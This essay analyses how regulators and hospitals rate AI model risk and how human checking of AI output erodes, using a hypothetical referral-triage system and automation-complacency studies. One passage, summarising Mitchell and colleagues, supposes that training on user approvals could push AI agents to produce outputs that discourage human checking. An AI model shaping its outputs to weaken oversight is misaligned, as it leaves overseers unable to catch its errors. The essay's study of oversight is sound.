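The FDA took the ideas of question of interest, context of use and model risk from ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in an artificial hip. Engineers can check the equations in such a model and compare its results with measurements from an artificial hip in a test rig. Because AI models learn from data rather than being built from such equations, the FDA borrowed only the ideas behind the first three steps of its own framework and drew up a different list of tests for the fourth.

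The European Union's AI Act has a cruder version of the same idea. It imposes extra duties on systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must not profile people, and it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

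A provider therefore has only two categories, exempt and high-risk, whereas the FDA and the military have several grades. The hospital probably could not use the exemption anyway, because estimating the urgency of a named patient's illness may well count as profiling. If the system is a medical device, it can also be high-risk under a separate route, to which the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply.

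The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the text passed in 2024, the duties for listed high-risk uses start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these start dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A provider should check the latest consolidated text before planning around any of these dates.

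### Where the referral letters fall

A hospital can borrow both tables, although the FDA wrote its guidance for drugs and the Department of Defense wrote its standard for military equipment. Under the FDA's approach, the question of interest is which patients can safely wait. The consequence is high in all three uses because a patient with an overlooked tumour may die, and only the AI system's influence differs between them.

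If the clerk never opens a letter, the system is the sole determinant, as with Drug A, and the model risk is high. If the clerk reads every letter, the hospital can argue for low influence and medium risk, as with Drug B. That comparison makes the clerk's check seem slightly more independent than it is, because measuring a vial gives a volume that doesn't depend on the model's output, while the clerk reads each letter with the system's mark already on it. Skimming falls somewhere between the two, and the FDA gives no example showing where.

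The military categories take more interpretation. With no clerk, the system is autonomous, which is category 1. When a clerk reads every letter, the system fits category 2, in which there is time for a safeguard to catch the mistake. The vendor might prefer to call the system influential because it only gives advice, but that category is for systems where nobody has to act to avoid an accident, and here the clerk has to overrule a wrong mark or the patient waits. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and the hospital has only one clerk. If the clerk skims, category 2 might still be justified, though a strict assessor would choose category 1.

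| What the clerk does | Model influence (FDA) | Model risk (FDA) | Control category (MIL-STD-882E) | Level of rigor if a delay could kill | Level of rigor if the worst outcome is a permanent partial disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every letter | Low | Medium | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Skims | Between low and high | Medium to high | 2 or 1 | 1 | 2 or 1 |
| Never opens a letter | High | High | 1 | 1 | 1 |

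In the FDA's scheme, the clerk's careful reading lowers the risk rating, but in the military one it makes no difference when a mistake could kill, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to level 1. To reach level 2, the hospital would need further safeguards. For example, the clerk could sort each letter before seeing the mark, and a simple keyword rule could send any letter that mentions certain symptoms to a nurse. At level 2, the hospital would not need the code analysis, which it could hardly carry out on a rented model anyway.

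On the earlier figures, a careful clerk prevents 90% of the harm. A scheme that gives no credit for this seems too harsh, and it removes one of the hospital's reasons to employ the clerk. The FDA's rating fits these figures better, provided the clerk actually reads the letters. If nobody has shown that, the military level is safer.

### When applicants rate their own reliance

All these procedures start from a description that the applicant or its supplier writes, and both gain from describing a modest role. At the hospital, the permitted error rate is ten times higher if the application includes a clerk who reads every letter. If the clerk ends up reading none, up to ten times as many patients are harmed as the hospital meant to tolerate.

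Lowering the influence rating is sometimes right. The FDA lists adding other kinds of evidence to the decision as one remedy for a model that is not credible enough for its risk. The company can also test more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or give up the planned use. The sponsor of Drug A might add a blood test some hours after the dose and send home only participants who pass it. This would really reduce the model's influence, because a participant whom the model misjudged could still fail the test. Having a doctor sign the model's list might lower the rating just as much without changing anything for the participants.

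As its main safeguard, the FDA's draft guidance strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they start testing. The agency can conclude at the end that the evidence is too weak for the risk. This safeguard works only if the company comes forward. When companies monitor drugs already on sale, they generally keep such documents in their own files and show them on request, for instance during an inspection. The company also first judges whether the guidance covers its use of AI, since uses that merely save office work are excluded.

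The draft has another gap after launch. The FDA asks companies to watch for changes in the model, its inputs and its performance, and to repeat some of the tests if necessary. It doesn't ask them to check whether their staff have come to depend on the model more than the context of use stated.

Military buyers have more power over the rating. Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide, the buyer must approve any change a developer wants to make to the control categories or required tasks. Analysts rate severity by the worst case, before counting any safeguards, so a developer can't use a promised check to lower both ratings. For serious and high risks, *MIL-STD-882E* also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts the risk. After launch, the programme office has to consider changes in the users and the mission as well as the software.

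However, the buyer is not neutral, because it usually wants the system soon and within budget. The guide acknowledges that money and schedules may influence which tasks a programme drops, probably increasing risk. The problem would be worse at the hypothetical hospital, because the same organisation would buy the system, use it and write the description.

One military rule would help the hospital directly. For hazards that could be catastrophic or critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training as the only way to reduce the risk. An instruction to read every letter is a procedure. Under this rule, the hospital would also have to change the design, for instance by having the software withhold its mark until the clerk has opened the letter and entered a view. (What such a check is worth depends on how clerks behave with it, which takes a trial to find out.)

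The other schemes depend more on paperwork. IMDRF categories follow from the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for. If the statement covers several situations, the highest category applies, and a change to the statement calls for a new categorisation. If clerks stop reading letters, the statement stays the same, so nothing prompts a new categorisation. ASME V&V 40 is voluntary, and whoever receives the results is responsible for questioning the ratings.

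The EU's 2024 text requires a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption to document its reasons before it sells the system, register the system in a public database, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. These penalties are stronger than any a draft guidance can impose, but they come after the sale and fall on the provider. That provider may have described the system in good faith as a preparatory tool, then sold it to an employer that treats its output as the decision.

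A stricter alternative would be to always treat influence as high until the applicant proves otherwise. Applicants would then gain nothing from an empty promise. But a hospital that pays for careful checking would initially face the same evidence requirements as one that pays for none, so some hospitals would decide not to pay a clerk to do the checking.

A better rule would give provisional credit for a check if it leaves a record and the applicant has the staff to perform it. The measurements on Drug B would pass easily, because each one produces a number an inspector can ask to see. A clerk's attention leaves no record unless the software logs which letters the clerk opened, and even that log can't show how closely the clerk read them.

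An assessor can check the planned staffing before launch by timing how long it takes to read a letter carefully. If it takes three minutes, the hospital's 400 letters a day need 20 hours of reading, which is the work of three clerks. An application that includes a plan to read every letter in full but budgets for only one clerk should get the rating for skimming at best.

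## Predicting how far operators will stop checking

An application for approval describes how a clerk will work with an AI system that the clerk has not yet used. The clerk hasn't yet seen it get thousands of letters right or fallen behind on a busy Monday, so even an honest, well-staffed plan is likely to understate how heavily the hospital will come to rely on the system.

In the hypothetical hospital, a clerk who reads carefully rarely finds a mistake. The system marks 89,400 letters a year as not urgent, and 200 of those marks are wrong, so a clerk who reads the slow queue finds an overlooked urgent patient about once in 447 letters. At three minutes a letter, finding each patient takes about 22 hours. With a new model that makes half as many mistakes of each kind, it would take about 45 hours. A clerk who starts to skip letters also gets no warning, because an unopened letter that was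 marked wrongly looks the same as one that was marked correctly.

That is an argument about incentives, and a conscientious clerk might keep reading anyway. To predict how far checking will fall, the hospital needs evidence of what people do in this position. Much of that evidence comes from aviation, where psychologists have studied the problem for decades.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who mostly watches for failures and takes over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a process that rarely goes wrong, and taking over requires skills they no longer practise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to current AI and stress that operators are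 least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where their judgement matters most.

At the hospital, the system gets the straightforward letters right. The clerk's check matters only for the others, such as one that mentions weight loss once in a paragraph about knee pain. A clerk who has spent a year confirming the system's marks has had little recent practice judging such letters unaided.

Bainbridge offered an argument, with no measurement of how often operators miss a failure. Experiments in the 1990s began to supply one.

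### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work in a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

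Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described a version of the experiment with 24 participants in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability the routine detected 14 and left two to the participant, and at low reliability it detected nine and left seven. The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in each of the next eleven. The variable group was soon detecting more than 80% of the routine's failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

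A system that gets 99% of letters right week after week resembles the constant routine. But the experiment measured the effect of steadiness, and it doesn't show that people check an accurate system less than an inaccurate one. Within the constant group, participants whose routine missed two malfunctions per block did about as well as those whose routine missed seven, though this comparison involved few people and could easily have missed a difference. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance when automation is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

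### Following the machine against the instruments

Psychologists call it an error of omission when an operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and an error of commission when the operator follows a wrong instruction. The best-known comparison of people with and without an automated aid is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment of this kind in which 80 students handled 100 events in a flight simulator. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

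The aid did not flag six of the events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

They did this even though they did not think the aid was nearly perfect. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time. The true figure was 94% for both.

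Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. Whether that is fair depends on how serious the errors are. The aid was worth having if every event matters equally, but if the events it missed are the ones that cause accidents, five more correct routine responses may not make up for them.

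The students with the aid were almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself, roughly as one would expect if they had largely stopped adding their own judgement. This is bad news for a hospital that counts on the clerk to make the combination safer than the software alone.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Telling students during training that they must verify instructions did not help significantly either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission.

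Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself, and that the bias affects experts and teams as well as novices. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the students who learned about the problem still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The hospital could reasonably give its clerks such training, but their attendance would not justify entering a 10% acceptance rate in its application.

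### How much of the job the machine takes over

A system that only lists the symptoms in a letter leaves the clerk more to do than one that marks the letter urgent. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people cope worse with failures when the machine does more of the job. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if performance always worsens.

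More automation was associated with better performance while it worked (a correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29). The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared machines that analyse information with machines that choose the action. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure rests on only two experiments.

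If this holds for referrals, replacing the mark with a list of symptoms would keep the clerk better prepared, but work on ordinary days would be somewhat slower and less accurate. The comparison is limited because people in the experiments knew that the automation had stopped and that they had to take over, whereas a clerk gets no such signal when the mark on a letter is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies sensibly, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. Students were also the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. The objection applies less strongly to the clerk, because sorting letters is simpler than running a nuclear plant, but it is still a good reason to treat a predicted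 acceptance rate as provisional until the hospital has measured its own.

### Why people stop checking

Of the reasons operators stop checking, competing work has the clearest experimental support. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency appeared when people also had to steer and manage fuel. A clerk who only checks letters may therefore keep checking better than one who also answers the telephone, and the hospital can find out before launch which job it is creating.

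It is less clear what people do with the attention they save. Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, and they found the work just as hard. The hospital shouldn't assume that time saved on the letters will go into something useful.

Rarity is a separate problem, because even an attentive person can overlook something that almost never happens. The clerk in the slow queue sees an overlooked urgent case less than once a day among about 358 letters. We can learn little about this situation from the early experiments, because their failures were much more common. Even the more reliable routine in the 1992 report missed one malfunction in eight, a rate more than 50 times that of wrong marks in the slow queue. Detection plausibly gets worse when failures are much rarer, and this is part of Bainbridge's argument, but these experiments did not measure it.

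An automated cue can also replace a person's own search. Students without an aid had to scan the gauges, but students with one could wait for an announcement, and they missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Similarly, a clerk can take a "not urgent" mark to mean that there is nothing to look for. More time would not necessarily help, but withholding the mark until the clerk has recorded a judgment might, because the clerk would then have to search the letter first.

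Complacency can develop within half an hour, but manual skill fades more slowly. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks, and their manual performance showed no lasting decline. Months of automation might still make people worse at the task.

The most striking measurement of that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before its introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after.

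Detection fell by about a fifth, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study did not randomly assign examinations to the period before or after, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of it. The study measured the decline in detection, and its authors propose lost skill as the explanation.

If the clerk's ability to spot wrong marks fell by the same proportion, a clerk who still read every letter would catch about 71% of mistakes instead of 90%, and the number accepted each year would rise from 100 to about 290. The hospital's logs would still show the clerk opening every letter, as planned.

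### Evidence that people resist machines

Other research suggests that people rely on machines too little. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

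The results conflict less than the titles suggest. In the first set of experiments, people turned away from an algorithm after watching it fail, while in the second they mostly had no record of its failures. On this reading, a clerk's reliance might depend on which mistakes the clerk sees. The 800 routine letters that the system wrongly marks urgent are easy to discover because a specialist soon complains about them, but most of the 200 overlooked patients go unnoticed for weeks. A clerk could come to distrust urgent marks, where mistakes usually do little harm, and still trust the other marks.

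Experts can also underuse current AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement in their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, which is a mistake if both come partly from the same image. Extra information about the patient did help. By contrast, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) asked students to judge how much of a news article a person had written, and found that they relied more on advice from GPT-4 than on advice from other students.

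An experiment with teachers shows that professionals can defer to AI in only one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The teachers also saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

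When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as coming from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. With harsh marks, the label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and the rest are uncertain.

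Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is weaker than the main result because they asked about these perceptions after the teachers had graded, and they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the marks were harsh or generous. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment measured the effect of a label and could not show what happens after months of correct marks.

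When the mark carried a colleague's name, the average teacher ended up well over a point away from the fair mark, though adding up the correct answers would have given it exactly. That gap deserves as much attention as the effect of the label, because it shows that having somebody check a mark does not guarantee a correction, whoever produced it.

This research doesn't settle whether the hospital's clerks will defer to the system or resist it. The hospital can still use a separate acceptance rate for each kind of mistake, since a clerk may readily overrule a needless urgent mark but let a wrong "not urgent" stand. When deciding how much evidence to require, it is safer to assume that clerks will rely on the system too much, because the plan already promises careful checking and the harm comes from finding out too late that the checking has stopped.

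### Language models and agents

Most of the founding experiments used gauges and short fixed messages. Operators of language models have to judge fluent text, and there may be no single right answer to compare it with. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a confident style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human involvement, give people still more to check. Mitchell and colleagues draw on work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence of how people check, but it doesn't measure what share of the agents' mistakes they accept.

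Suppose the hospital replaces its triage system with an agent that reads the letter, looks up the patient's record, sets the urgency, books the appointment and writes to the family doctor. If the clerk has to approve all five steps for 400 letters a day, that makes 2,000 approvals, which leaves about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. It would still be true to write in the application that a person authorises every action.

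Mitchell and colleagues call the result of such arrangements "approval fatigue". They argue more broadly that supervising an AI system wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Studies have measured some of the effects it describes, such as the decline in attention to steady automation. Other parts of the argument rest on developers' accounts of their own boredom, or on early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Neither shows that these developers or writers have become worse at finding mistakes.

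The paper's most original claim is that training could favour outputs that discourage checking. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired clerk approves quickly, especially when the summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training could produce more outputs that discourage checking, and the clerk would then check even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper describes the loop only as possible and reports no measurement of the whole of it.

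Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a plan that is already under way, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons adaptation may be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. People might learn which steps need attention, particularly if their employer tells them about mistakes found later.

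Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not read them. A further objection is that better alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, will make supervision unnecessary. The authors reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. For a narrow task like sorting letters, though, the objection is hard to dismiss, because if mistakes become rare enough, it no longer matters much whether anyone checks.

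Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss the errors of AI models that are usually right. Their concern is a reason to look for complacency in banks, but it doesn't measure how common complacency is there.

### A better model that does more harm

The hospital now replaces its model with one that gets 0.5% of letters wrong instead of 1%. Under the old model, the clerk accepted 10% of the mistakes:

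100,000 letters × 1% wrong × 10% accepted = 100 accepted errors a year

The new model is right so consistently that the clerk gradually stops reading most letters and comes to accept half of its mistakes:

100,000 letters × 0.5% wrong × 50% accepted = 250 accepted errors a year

At the same rate of harm as before, that means 25 harmed patients a year instead of 10, even though the model's error rate fell by half. Accepted errors increase whenever the acceptance rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, and here the acceptance rate rose fivefold.

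None of the experiments shows that halving an error rate makes people accept five times as many mistakes. The 50% figure is an assumption, but Skitka's results suggest it isn't extreme.

| Share of errors accepted | Where the figure comes from | Accepted errors a year, old model (1% wrong) | Accepted errors a year, new model (0.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The careful clerk in the hospital's plan | 100 | 50 |
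| 43% | Wrong instructions followed by students who had learned about such errors | 430 | 215 |
| 50% | A clerk who skims | 500 | 250 |
| 65% | Wrong instructions followed by students in the 80-person experiment | 650 | 325 |
| 100% | Nobody opens the letters | 1,000 | 500 |

In every row the new model does less harm than the old one, but the upgrade could also lead staff to check less, which would move the hospital down the table. The students' acceptance rate was above 20%, the level that would cancel the new model's benefit, even after they learned about the problem. They were not hospital staff and were not sorting letters, so the two middle figures from the experiments are better used as a stress test than as a forecast.

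The hospital may still be right to use the new model, since sorting by hand produces far more mistakes, but it can't approve the model by assuming its clerks will be as vigilant as the old clerk. Unless it has measured how its own clerks behave after months of routine use, it should require enough evidence for an acceptance rate of at least 50%, and for 100% if the clerks have other work to do and nobody will notice when they stop reading.

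## Measuring how much operators rely on the system

The hospital has to measure the acceptance rate before it can claim that the rate is below 50%. Counting how often its clerks agree with the AI system isn't enough, because the system is right 99% of the time, so even a clerk who checks every mark carefully will agree with nearly all of them. The count is more informative if the hospital also knows what the clerk would have decided alone.

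### Answering before and after the advice

Researchers usually measure reliance with a judge-advisor design, which comes from research on advice between people. The decision-maker, or "judge", gives an answer, sees the advice and then answers again. At the hospital, a clerk would mark a letter urgent or not urgent, see the system's mark and then enter a final one. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected answers in steps like these.

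Such experiments produce three simple measures:

Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all answers

Switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a clerk marks 500 test letters, disagrees with the system on 60 of them at first, and switches to the system's answer on 42 of those. The switch rate is 70%. The agreement rate is 96%, but mostly because the clerk had independently reached the same answer as the system on the other 440 letters.

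Weight of advice measures reliance when the answers are numbers. If the clerk thinks a patient can wait 12 weeks, the system recommends 4, and the clerk settles on 6, the weight is (6 − 12) / (4 − 12) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the clerk ignored the advice, and 1 means the clerk adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. For example, a clerk who moves from 5 weeks to 2 after advice of 4 gets a weight of 3.

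These formulas don't include the right answer, so they don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. The clerk's 42 switches could have corrected 42 mistakes or introduced many new ones.

### Good switches and bad switches

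Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, replace the switch rate with two rates that take the right answer into account:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A letter is either urgent or not, so whenever the clerk and the system disagree, one of them is right. Suppose the system was right in 40 of 60 disagreements, and the clerk switched to its answer in 30 of those. Relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. The clerk was right in the other 20 but kept the original answer in only 8, so relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. In total, the clerk switched in 42 of the 60 disagreements, or 70%, and got 38 letters right. Another clerk could switch just as often but get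 58 right, by switching in all 40 cases where the system was right and only 2 where it was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. That suits studies of how advice changes minds, but the hospital needs to know what share of all the system's mistakes gets through. Suppose the system marked 50 of the 500 test letters wrongly, and the clerk had independently made the same mistake on 30 of them. The clerk then accepts those 30 mistakes plus the 12 they wrongly switched to, for an error acceptance rate of 42/50, or 84%. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 would give only 60%.

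Raees and Papangelis list a definition of overreliance that divides the bad switches by all disagreements, which gives a third figure of 12/60, or 20%. A vendor could truthfully report 20%, 60% or 84% for the same clerk, so the hospital should always ask which denominator the vendor used.

The two rates also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI model. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

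However, participants kept 71.9% of their right answers and so gave up 28.1%. They switched about as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, as we would expect from people who mostly stuck to their first answer and could not tell good advice from bad. A second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the model highlighted, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The highlighting may have helped them a little, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant.

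Combining good and bad advice in a single score makes such patterns hard to see. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital that looked only at the overall score might conclude that explanations help clerks catch mistakes, although the experiment found no evidence of that.

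### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

A clerk who accepts a wrong mark may still have chosen well. If the system is right in nine out of ten disagreements and nothing in the letters shows when it is wrong, the clerk should always accept the system's mark. The clerk's relative self-reliance would then be zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

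Suppose that 40 of the 60 disagreements concern short letters, on which the system is right 35 times. The other 20 concern long letters, on which it is right only 5 times. The ideal decision-maker, who knows these rates, follows the system on short letters and the clerk's first mark on long ones, and gets 35 + 15 = 50 right. Always following the system would get 40 right, and always keeping the first mark would get 20. Judging case by case can therefore get at most 10 more letters right than the better fixed policy.

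The actual clerk got 38 right, 12 fewer than the ideal. To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues imagine someone who follows the system exactly as often as the clerk did, 42 times, but picks the best letters on which to do so. This person follows it on all 40 short letters and two long ones, and can expect to get 49 right. Dividing each part of the shortfall by the possible gain of 10 gives two losses:

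Reliance loss = (50 − 49) / 10 = 0.1

Discrimination loss = (49 − 38) / 10 = 1.1

The clerk got one fewer letter right by following the system slightly too often, and 11 fewer by following it on the wrong letters. Telling the clerk to trust the system less would help little unless it also changed which marks the clerk questioned. Telling the clerk that the system is less reliable on long letters could help much more.

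Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

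The method is harder to apply than the example suggests. It covers only a choice between the person's answer and the system's, and someone has to estimate how well the ideal decision-maker would do. That estimate depends on how the hospital groups the letters, and real letters don't clearly fall into two groups. If the hospital treats every letter as unique, the ideal decision-maker knows each answer and gets all 60 right, which raises the clerk's shortfall from 12 letters to 22. If it groups letters too coarsely, it underestimates what a good clerk could achieve. Guo and colleagues used the first approach for their main results and reached the same conclusions with a version of the second.

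### Why laboratory figures may not carry over

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can change how much they rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first prepares people mentally and may reduce overreliance, but may also anchor them to their first answer, which could explain why participants in their study took so little advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on it the right amount, but were slightly worse at telling which of its predictions to follow.

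If the hospital's clerks normally see the mark and the letter together, a test in which they answer first will probably make them look more independent than they are. The hospital can avoid this by planting wrong marks among the clerks' ordinary letters and counting how many the clerks accept, which measures the error acceptance rate directly. This doesn't show whether the mark misled the clerk or the clerk would have made the same mistake alone, but accepting the error would make a patient wait too long in either case. The wrong marks need to be rare, because a clerk who finds one in every second letter will start reading more carefully. The software also has to correct them before they affect anyone.

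A hospital that withholds the mark until the clerk has entered a view doesn't have this problem. The clerk's routine work then follows the judge-advisor design, and the software records a first and a final answer for every letter.

Laboratory studies also differ from real work in their participants and stakes. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly people recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI system. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer. It isn't obvious which way these differences bias the results. People with little to lose may not bother to check, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth more to them. But a short session gives participants little time to become complacent, and few studies track how reliance changes over time.

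Questionnaires are a cheap alternative, but they predict behaviour poorly. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Participants who reported more trust took more good advice and kept fewer of their own right answers, but both relationships were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, questionnaire scores predicted behaviour better, but explained only about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why clerks skip letters, since a clerk who thinks the system is infallible needs a different remedy from one who has no time to read.

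### Long answers that are partly right

All the rates so far count an output as either accepted or rejected. Language models often produce long texts that are partly right and partly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may agree with a model's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and that it is unclear whether either counts as reliance. In a long conversation, the user may have no first answer of their own to compare with, because the model has influenced their thinking from the start.

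One suggested measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's draft into the final text, usually divided by the length. Suppose the hospital's system drafts a reply to a family doctor that contains ten factual statements, one of them a wrong dose. If a clerk rewrites the greeting and the last paragraph but leaves the dose, the edit distance is large even though the clerk has accepted the only mistake. If the clerk instead corrects the dose by changing a single digit, the edit distance is close to zero.

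The hospital would learn more from another of their suggestions, measuring acceptance for each component of the output. An expert could list the wrong statements in a set of drafts and count how many remain in the texts that clerks send. This is again an error acceptance rate, but for statements instead of letters. It takes more work than counting edits, and it misses important omissions unless the expert lists those too.

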